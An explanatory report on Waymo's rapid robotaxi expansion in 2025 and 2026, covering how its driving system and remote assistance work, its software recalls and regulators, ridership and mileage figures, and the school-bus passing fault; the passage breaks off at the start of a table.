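# Waymo's growth and its operating failures in 2025 and 2026

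## What Waymo runs, who oversees it, and what was reported in August 2026

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver in the car. It started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns it. Its robotaxi service is the largest in the United States. Passengers hail a car through an app. The sensors, computers and software that drive each car form an automated driving system, or ADS, which Waymo calls the Waymo Driver. The fifth and sixth generations of the system are in service.

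In August 2026 The New York Times published a report by Emmy Martin on Waymo's growth and failures. The original headline used "edge cases", the industry's term for rare or unplanned situations that the driving software handles badly or wasn't built for. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted the text on August 15 under a plainer headline, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*.

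Martin claimed that edge cases "appear to be piling up" as Waymo expands. She pointed to a fleet that had more than quintupled since early 2025, to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, along with more frequent federal recalls and a string of incidents. These included a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 that left nearly 1,600 cars stopped for at least two minutes, and the evening of July 4, 2026, when Waymo cars blocked streets around the city's fireworks.

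Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a specialist in autonomous vehicles, told her that the cars often fail to recognise that they are in trouble, and so never call for help. Matthew Raifman, who heads research on driverless cars and policy at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the term "edge cases". Marathons and festivals fill big cities on ordinary weekends, he said, so some of these situations are "edge cases for autonomous vehicles, but not necessarily edge cases for transportation". Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle defects and recalls, had made the same objection about emergency scenes in a letter of July 8.

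Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, acknowledged that the rollouts had sped up, and said this was because software from one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. He did not agree that failures were growing, and cited the company's figure of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, told Martin that the rate of edge cases was falling.

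Karp and Martin can both be right, because Martin cited the number of recalls and incidents, while Karp made a claim about the rate of failure, for which the report gives no figure. If a fleet grows fivefold while each car fails half as often, total failures still rise to two and a half times the original number.

### How the car drives

Waymo's cars sense their surroundings with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to measure the shape and position of nearby objects in three dimensions. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, such as on traffic lights and street signs. Radar measures how fast objects are moving, and it works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai defends using all three against the view that cameras alone are enough.

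The software combines this picture with a detailed map that Waymo prepared in advance. Thirumalai describes the map as one more input alongside the sensors. Because the map already shows a street's permanent features, the onboard computer can focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The map helps least where road crews have just changed the layout, and the software has to rely on the sensors to correct it there.

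Next the software predicts what everyone else on the road will do. An early recall shows how this step can go wrong. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the car's lane. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. Several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. The second collision illustrates that cars running the same software share its faults until Waymo changes the code. Trujillo's account is that expansion has become easier because the software carries over to new cities, but its faults carry over too.

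The last step is choosing a path. The main system proposes one, and a separate layer of software, which Thirumalai calls a "hard backstop", checks it against physical limits and traffic law. The layer blocks any path that would break a limit or risk a collision. This check presumably depends on how accurately the car has perceived the scene. If no part of the system has registered that a lane is closed, a path into that lane will appear legal.

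### What happens when the software is unsure

The mildest response is to slow down, as the cars do when fog thickens or rain gets heavier. The next is remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere answer queries from the car or suggest what it should do, without steering it directly. If the software cannot continue driving, it is supposed to bring the car to what California's rules call a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over in a safe place.

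Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the arrangement in a letter of February 17, 2026, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published with the replies of six other companies. When the software encounters an ambiguous scene, it sends a request to a free agent certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, and others are more involved, such as how to get around an obstacle. The agent answers, the software accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to the pool to help other cars. The process takes seconds on average. The software controls the car throughout, and McNamara wrote that in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

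He listed one tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. At the time of the letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any moment for some 3,000 cars, or one agent for roughly 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Half of the agents work in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan. The U.S. agents include an Event Response Team that deals with collisions, police and towing. A separate roadside crew goes out to cars that cannot move.

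Such thin staffing is workable because the agents do not watch the cars. They wait for requests. This is where Koopman's criticism bites: a car whose software has misread a scene with confidence has no reason to send one, and no agent is looking. (Koopman also told Martin that Waymo's remedy has been to hand control of the car to a remote human operator. On McNamara's account that overstates it, because the agents only advise.)

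The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates accidents, found that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, cites the case against Waymo's assurance that its software refuses unsafe suggestions. No one outside the companies knows how often the cars need help, and all seven refused to tell Markey. McNamara called the figure a trade secret but said requests per mile had fallen materially over time.

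### Where and when the cars may drive

A company's scope of operation, which engineers call its "operational design domain", is the set of roads, weather conditions and times in which it lets its cars drive without a human. Waymo's scope has an outer and an inner boundary.

California approves the outer boundary on where and when Waymo's cars can drive. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the state's permit covers every type of road including freeways, every speed limit, all hours of the day, and all rain and fog. It excludes widespread snow or ice on the road and anywhere outside an approved map. Waymo sets the inner boundary and can change it at any time, for some cars or all of them. For example, it can keep cars away from a parade, off certain roads in a storm, or out of a street where one car has just run into an unplanned closure.

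Waymo is supposed to expand its operations more slowly. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith, Ludwick and colleagues, 2020) describes a formal review before any significant expansion, followed by a start on a small scale. Because the permit is so broad, Waymo itself sets most of the practical limits on where its cars go on a given day.

### What a recall means when the company owns every car

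The American recall system developed around privately owned cars. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to NHTSA and writes to the owners, who take their cars to a dealer for repair. Waymo owns all of its cars, so its recalls don't involve outside owners or dealers. They are software recalls, in which the company formally reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually fixes it by updating the software while the cars stay in service.

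A recall filing often comes after the repair. When Waymo recalled its software over stopped school buses, every affected car had the new version by November 17, 2025. The company decided on a recall on December 2 and submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on December 10. The report lists 3,067 vehicles and gives the share with the defect as 100%. Headlines tend to repeat such figures, which count every car that ran the faulty software, whether or not it ever misbehaved.

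When no repair exists yet, Waymo applies an interim remedy, a restriction that holds until there is a final fix. On April 20, 2026, the day one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo limited its cars' operation through weather controls and map changes, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Three weeks later, the regulator's acknowledgement letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), still listed the final remedy as under development and required Waymo to file an amended report once the remedy was ready. NHTSA also reminded Waymo to file the progress reports that routinely follow a recall, eight quarterly and then three annual.

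Federal law bars a manufacturer from selling a vehicle with a reported defect until it fixes the defect, as NHTSA pointed out to Waymo in 2024. The ban has little effect on Waymo because the company has never offered its cars for sale. Operating restrictions are what take Waymo's cars off a road, and either the company or a state regulator can impose them with or without a recall.

### The Field Safety Committee and the Safety Board

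Webb and colleagues describe the two internal bodies that make these decisions at Waymo, both of which are named throughout its filings. The Field Safety Committee has members from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams. It reviews reports of problems on the road and decides how to respond. For urgent cases, engineers are on call around the clock with authority to stop all or part of the fleet. The Safety Board sits above the committee and consists of executives from safety, engineering and product. It handles issues that need senior management, including whether to conduct a recall.

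In practice the committee acts first, and the board decides days or weeks later. On October 30, 2025 the committee ordered an urgent software change for the school bus fault, and the board decided on a recall almost five weeks later. On May 19, 2026 the committee restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed lanes. The board took up the matter on June 1, asked for more information and decided on June 8, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). After the flood in April, the board took four days to decide.

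Karp told Martin that the recent recalls were proactive, and the filings show that Waymo restricted or repaired its cars before it declared a defect. But the company does not always decide on a recall alone. Before the recall over the towed pickup, Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA on five dates between December 15, 2023 and February 7, 2024, and it wrote in its filing that it had "carefully considered" points the regulator raised.

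### Who can do what

Outside the company, authority over robotaxis is split between federal, state and local bodies. The two state agencies in the table govern California only.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Investigate defects, oversee or order recalls, check whether an earlier recall worked (a "recall query"), write federal vehicle safety standards | Does not license taxi services |
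| NTSB | Investigate accidents and recommend changes | Cannot impose rules |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Permit driverless cars on the state's roads; restrict, suspend or revoke that permit | Does not authorise paid rides |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Permit the cars to carry paying passengers; approve the company's passenger safety plan | Relies on the DMV for permission to drive |
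| Cities in California | Send police to report violations; keep the cars out of an area during an emergency | Do not issue the permits |

NHTSA and the NTSB can investigate the same event. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the system had been cautious enough, and the NTSB opened a parallel inquiry, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Only NHTSA's inquiry can lead to a compulsory recall.

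In California, Waymo needs approval from the DMV and then from the CPUC. The DMV approved a larger territory, including San Diego and Sacramento, on November 21, 2025. In January 2026, Waymo was still asking the CPUC to accept an updated passenger safety plan, which was required before it could carry paying customers there.

The DMV can act against Waymo the fastest, and its rules became stricter in 2026. Since July 1, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, the law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Koopman was not worried about whether the notices carry a fine. He argued in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a few hundred dollars mean little to a large company, and that keeping score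 might be enough to change its behaviour. The DMV investigates after a notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if it cannot fix the problem, according to a department statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026). Waymo was banned from California's freeways by late November 2026, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

Cities have the least formal power, although the cars have blocked their streets. The new state rules let local officials close an area to the cars electronically during an emergency and require companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. A city has to ask for anything broader. After the July 4 fireworks, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary requesting state standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies. On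 July 28 he backed a federal bill that would require companies to staff a hotline for emergency crews.

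## How fast the service has grown

Karp's claim that failures are becoming rarer depends on how much Waymo drives. The company releases figures on the size of its service in round numbers and at irregular intervals. The table lists its figures for paid rides, cars, metropolitan areas open to at least some of the public, and rider-only miles (those driven with no human driver or safety monitor in the car).

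| Period | Paid rides a week | Cars | Areas with public riders | Total rider-only miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | over 100,000 | – | 3 | – |
| Early 2025 | 250,000 (April) | fewer than 800 | – | – |
| November–December 2025 | over 250,000 | 3,067 | 5 | 171 million |
| February–March 2026 | 400,000, then 500,000 | about 3,000 | 10 | over 220 million |
| April–June 2026 | no new figure | 3,791, then 3,871 | 11 | over 270 million |
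| October–November 2026 | "over half a million" | 4,488 | 15 | over 300 million |

The number of areas Waymo serves tripled in the year to November 2026. Its fleet grew by a little under half in that year, after roughly quadrupling during 2025. The phrase "growing faster than ever" in The Star's headline is therefore true of the number of areas, but apparently not of the number of cars.

### Paid rides and the goal of a million a week

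Waymo's customers took more than 100,000 paid rides a week by August 20, 2024, double the number in May, according to *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024). Weekly paid rides reached 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in early February 2026. In late March, Waymo announced 500,000. Oh calculated in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that this is about 50 rides a minute.

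After that, Waymo stopped announcing new milestones. Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its July and October earnings calls, and on November 17 a Waymo spokesperson said only that the service handled "over half a million trips each week", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

Waymo's ridership may have kept growing in 2025 even while the weekly figure it quoted stayed the same. In November, The Robot Report noted, Waymo was still quoting "over a quarter of a million" rides a week, seven months after it first reached that level. But Waymo (2026) counted 15 million rides for all of 2025, an average of about 288,000 a week.

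In December 2025, Waymo (2025) wrote that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It will almost certainly miss that target. FutureSearch estimates that Waymo gave between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week in late November. California's official data point to the same range. They show about 357,000 rides a week in September, when the state had a little over half of Waymo's cars. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was around 640,000. That figure is probably a little high, since cars in newly opened cities presumably find fewer riders.

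*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives a much higher figure, which would put Waymo close to its goal already, but it is probably more than a million too high. Herger started from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone and scaled up by the number of cars. That number was actually the monthly average for all of California in the second quarter.

### Cars and miles

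Waymo keeps its exact fleet size private, and the most precise counts come from its recall filings. They list 3,067 cars in the December 2025 school bus recall, 3,791 in the April 2026 recall over flooded roads, 3,871 in June and 4,488 in November.

These counts can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to growth, because each filing covers only the cars that ran particular software during a particular period. They can also include cars in testing or out of service. Still, other estimates are close. A city-by-city breakdown by Bloomberg, which Herger reproduced, totaled at least 3,800 cars on September 1.

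That breakdown also shows that Waymo spreads its cars unevenly. San Francisco had more than 1,200, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500. The eight areas that had opened since February 2026 had roughly 500 in total, and San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had dozens each. Waymo still did most of its driving, and so had most of its chances to fail, in the cities it had served longest.

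Waymo's rider-only miles totalled 171 million at the end of 2025. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million by the end of March, and Waymo also reported more than 270 million by the end of June. Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the total had passed 300 million by late October. It had already passed that mark before October began, because Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone between July and September.

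FutureSearch estimates that Waymo's cars drove roughly 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter and 6 million by November 24. Dividing those figures by the number of cars in the recalls gives about 1,000 miles per car per week in the second quarter and 1,300 in November. The mismatch between the recall counts makes these averages rough, but each car seems to have been driving about a third further by November.

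### Why some counts give 13 areas and others 15

Waymo opens a city in stages. It first offers driverless rides only to employees, then gradually admits members of the public from a waitlist, and finally lets anyone with the app hail a ride. Counts of the cities it serves differ depending on which stage is considered open.

In August 2024 the service covered Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Austin and Atlanta had joined by November 2025, and Miami by early February 2026. Later that month Waymo added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, expanding from six areas to ten, as Liedtke reported for the Associated Press. Nashville followed in April.

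Martin counted 15 metropolitan areas in August 2026, but the public could ride in only 11 of them. The other four were presumably Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, where Waymo had announced in July that it would start with its own employees (Quartz, 2026). Denver, San Diego and Tampa took their first public riders on September 1, and Las Vegas was open to the public by October 21.

So by late October all 15 carried at least some of the public. But in mid-November Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave Waymo's total as 13 operating areas, while Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gave 15. The likeliest explanation is that the lower count leaves out Denver and Las Vegas. Waymo had opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone on October 14 without including Denver, and a week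 later it was still admitting riders in Las Vegas gradually. (Herger adds San José to his list as a separate city, although Waymo treats it as part of the Bay Area.)

The time between first public riders and open access has become shorter in some cities. It was about six months in Dallas and Houston and about eight in San Antonio, but two or three months in Nashville and six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. This supports Trujillo's statement that rollouts have sped up, but it doesn't show whether the reason is that the software now carries over from city to city, as he says.

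Even so, Waymo is behind its own plans. In February it said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By late October it had added nine, all in the United States, and listed 15 more American cities as "up next".

### Empty miles in California

California is the only state here with detailed public data, because Waymo reports to the CPUC every quarter. Hubbard (2026) analysed the figures for the third quarter of 2026 in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier.

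Weekly rides fell from an average of 315,000 in June to about 288,000 in July and August, and the third quarter as a whole was 3% below the second. Hubbard links the drop to Waymo's suspension of freeway rides from May until the end of July. The September record was only about 8% above the weekly peak in April.

Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the second quarter but gave fewer rides. The share of miles with no passenger aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%.

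All taxis drive some miles empty to reach their next passenger, and electric robotaxis also have to return to a depot for charging and cleaning. At busy times, trips tend to run in one direction, so cars must drive back to where the demand is. A company can reduce empty miles by matching cars to nearby riders, and Waymo had been getting better at this. Raifman found earlier that the share of miles with a passenger aboard had risen from 45% to about 58%. Waymo lost about half of that gain in the third quarter.

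Much of the increase came from cars with no ride assigned, whose mileage rose 50% in one quarter. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons but stresses that the data cannot establish the cause. Waymo kept adding cars through July and August, when demand was weak, so it may have had more than it needed. It was also preparing new territory, which may have required driving without riders. The freeway network was only partly restored, so the cars may also have been in the wrong places.

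Waymo can afford to have more cars than its riders need for a while. Hong reports that it raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

The relationship between rides and miles comes down to a short formula:

total miles = rides × average trip length ÷ share of miles with a passenger

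Total mileage rose 18% between the second and third quarters, although rides fell 3%. The average trip grew about 8%, from 3.93 to 4.25 miles. The share of miles driven with a passenger fell from 58.9% to 52.1%, which on its own raises total mileage by about 13%. Multiplied together, these three changes produce the 18% increase. More than four million of the roughly five million extra miles were driven without a passenger.

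The number of cars can change at a different rate from rides and miles, because Waymo can run each car for more hours, send it on longer trips or leave it parked. For failure rates, miles reflect exposure better than rides do, because an empty car can still enter a flooded street or block a fire engine. Dividing incidents by rides would have made the cars look worse in the third quarter even if they had driven as well as before.

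Waymo declined to answer Senator Markey's question, but the same data give a partial answer. The company reported that remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in California during the quarter. That is about four times for every 100 rides, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The rate per mile was the same in the second quarter, so by this measure the cars did not become more self-sufficient over those six months.

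### Freeways, airports, weather and new vehicles

Waymo has started driving on several new kinds of road since late 2025, which makes its six million miles a week harder to handle than the same distance on familiar streets would be.

Public freeway rides began in November 2025 in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Tolomia (2026) lists Miami as a fourth freeway market by May 2026, and Austin had become the fifth by November 2026. Errors on a freeway happen at higher speed, and a car that runs into trouble there has fewer safe places to stop. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market in May and again in November, after California intervened.

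Waymo began serving San Antonio's airport on October 14 and Harry Reid International in Las Vegas a week later. Airports are difficult to serve because kerbs are crowded and drivers stop without warning. In Las Vegas, the cars use dedicated pickup and drop-off zones, which should remove some of the difficulty. As of August, Waymo was also testing at Dallas Love Field and planned to begin driverless tests on Dallas freeways, the last step before offering freeway rides there.

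Waymo now operates in more varied weather too. Its early markets of Phoenix and coastal California are mostly dry and free of snow. Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa get torrential rain, and Denver, which opened in September, gets regular winter snow. Bad weather can still disrupt service in familiar places. Waymo paused service in the Bay Area on November 23 because of storms and began a gradual restart two days later.

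Waymo is also changing its vehicles. As of May 2026, most of the fleet were Jaguar SUVs, according to the Miami Herald. The sixth-generation Waymo Driver runs on the Ojai, a roomier vehicle from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and on the Hyundai Ioniq 5. In July, Waymo began testing the Hyundai on the road with a specialist aboard, and FutureSearch expects it to enter service in December. A new vehicle has its sensors in different positions and brakes and turns differently, so Waymo has to check that software that worked on the Jaguar also works on the new vehicle.

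Waymo also keeps expanding within the cities it already serves. Electrek (2026) estimated its service area at about 1,100 square miles in April 2026. In May Waymo said it would cover more than 1,400 square miles within weeks, and Bloomberg's figures for September add up to nearly 1,600. In late October Waymo added almost 250 more in about a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. The added area was about twice the size of its Los Angeles territory in September.

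The area Waymo reports to California grew even faster, from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18 counties, after the CPUC approved the larger territory in mid-August. The CPUC redacts the number of trips in each tract, so the public can't tell how much of that area the cars actually serve.

Thirumalai writes that the cars encounter "one in a million events" every week. If an event occurs once in a million miles, Waymo's cars would have encountered it about four times a week in the second quarter of 2026 and six times a week by late November, with no change in the software. New roads and weather can also make such an event more common per mile. Waymo rehearses rare situations in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car because, as Thirumalai concedes, it cannot find every edge case on the road.

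## Cars that passed stopped school buses

By January 2026, schools in Austin and Atlanta had recorded more than 30 cases in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus. A stopped bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median, while the rules for wider roads vary. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that January that the company's cars meet school buses thousands of times a week.

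### The Atlanta video

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. It first stopped, then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop arm. WXIA-TV, a local station, aired video of a Waymo car driving around the bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

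The video led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation (PE25013), an early stage of a defect investigation, on October 17. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, based on their discussions with Waymo and the roughly two million miles a week its cars were then driving.

### How an update broke behaviour that used to work

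In its filing for recall 25E084, which NHTSA published, Waymo said the fault came from an older feature and a newer one that worked badly together.

The older feature keeps Waymo's cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software determines that the car is in the way of one, it moves the car. This is usually helpful, because a robotaxi stopped in front of a city bus delays everyone on board.

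The newer feature was a revised method of predicting what other road users intend to do. It came with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo rolled out widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction to that bus. The older feature then made the car drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

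Waymo did not describe the tests it ran before the release, but tests of either part alone could have missed this problem. In a test of the older feature with the old predictions, the car would have passed by waiting, because the software predicted that the bus would stay put. Engineers might have tested the new predictions by comparing them with what vehicles did next, and the new method may well have done better overall. A prediction that a stopped bus is about to pull out is only a little early, so it would barely affect an average score.

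The fault shows up only when both parts run together and the test lasts long enough. A test that ended when the car stopped for the bus could also have missed the fault, since many of the affected cars did stop. To catch it, engineers would have had to keep the car beside a loading bus until the stop arm folded back in.

Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, but Koopman argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that those miles are weak evidence about a software version released in August, because the cars drove most of them on earlier versions. He also speculated that Waymo had switched to end-to-end machine learning, in which a trained model replaces many of the separate steps between sensing and driving. Waymo's filing mentions only the change in prediction, which would be enough to cause the fault by itself.

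The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on September 22, the same day as the Atlanta incident. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo did not name the city, so this may or may not be the car in the video. Waymo's own monitoring detected the event. In October, engineers investigating a rise in school bus incidents found the cause.

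Waymo then released a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, in stages between November 5 and 17. The hotfix makes the cars prioritize waiting for a school bus over getting out of its way. It also includes other improvements to how they behave around school buses. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations from September 25 to November 14 and knew of no collisions. It added that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians had kept working as the cars passed the buses.

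### What the cameras on Austin's buses recorded

The best public record comes from the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), which put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The cameras also catch thousands of human drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Nobody at the district had noticed a problem with Waymo until the Atlanta case prompted staff to review the footage. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said that bus drivers had not reported any of the violations.

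The district found 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district mailed the tickets to Waymo as the cars' registered owner. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that no Waymo car had struck a child in these incidents, but Pickford worried that one eventually could.

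The fault that prompted the recall probably does not account for all of the violations. Austin's began in the first week of classes, weeks before Waymo rolled out the faulty release widely. Blad reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine by late January 2026, the earliest in May 2025. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, and it described its October analysis as a study of "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that its cars had sometimes done so before.

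The videos also suggest more than one fault. Waymo's filing describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off too early. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that some videos show cars slowing or stopping before they drove past, but Koopman objected that in many others the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for Austin ISD, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. If there were several faults, the hotfix could have corrected the one in the recall and left the others.

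### Austin's request that Waymo stop during school hours

On November 5, the day the hotfix began to go out, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district's lawyers replied on November 20, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had come after Waymo's assurance. In one of the five, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

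The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law.

The last of those five violations happened by November 14, three days before the update had reached every car, so the cars involved may still have been running the old software. That weakens the violations as evidence against the hotfix, but they still show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

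Waymo refused to suspend service during the requested hours, Quartz reported. When it announced the recall on December 5, it repeated that it would not do so and that it considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Granting the request would have been expensive because the hours add up to more than eight a day and include both rush hours.

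Koopman suggested narrower measures. Waymo could route its cars around school bus stops, because Austin ISD has had a bus-tracking app since 2016 and school districts publish their stops with estimated times. It could also treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. In his view, a robotaxi has to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human in each specific situation, and the company should keep its cars out of any situation where they cannot yet do so.

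Waymo answered by citing its overall record, saying that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Koopman replied that a human driver could not get out of a school bus ticket by pointing to a good record.

Waymo's overall record is a reasonable argument against a full shutdown, because some passengers would switch to cars with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. This argument works poorly against the narrower measures, because they would have left most of the service running.

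On November 24, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, also emailed Waymo about Austin's letter. Her email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asked whether Waymo had stopped driving during those hours, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later, so Karp's description of the recent recalls as proactive fits the repair better than the recall itself.

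### Violations after the fix

The violations continued, and Austin ISD's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, School Transportation News reported, although Blad put it at 23 later that month. On December 19 a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child was about to cross to a waiting bus. Another drove past a bus on January 19 while children waited to cross, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*.

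Austin's cameras recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to November 14 and about 0.6 a week over the next two months. The true improvement was smaller, because schools closed for the holidays during that time. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update, which is probably true, but it had told the district that the update was a solution, and violations continued.

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo his buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and they ran tests for four hours. Waymo described this as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh said there were another two or three violations afterwards.

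Data on light patterns would help the software recognise that a bus is loading. It would do little to fix the fault in the recall, where the software had usually begun to yield to the bus and then misjudged whether the car was in its way. Waymo was apparently still working on recognising loading buses several weeks after the hotfix.

### The wrong answer from a remote agent

The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in which the problem was recognition.

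At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. It was daylight and clear, and the bus had its red lights on and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road.

The Waymo software sent remote assistance the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human-driven car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

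This failure differed from the one in the recall. The software correctly stopped the car and referred an uncertain situation to a human agent, which Koopman says the cars too often fail to do. The agent then gave the wrong answer. If the software had kept the car in place until the stop arms folded in, the agent's mistake would have done no harm. McNamara told Senator Markey that the software can reject an agent's advice, but here it accepted advice that conflicted with what the car's cameras should have shown.

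The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No". In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA had already told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or an agent may decide that a car can proceed. Waymo's answer was due on January 20, eight days after the incident.

The NTSB is also looking at similar incidents in Austin, including one on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It intends to issue safety recommendations once it determines the probable cause.

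### Did the recall fix the problem?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

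NHTSA has not published its total. The website Bot Mutiny read the agency's filing and reported that the total was marked confidential, in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Press accounts in November used older figures of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The available counts cover different things and different periods:

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
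|---|---|---|---|
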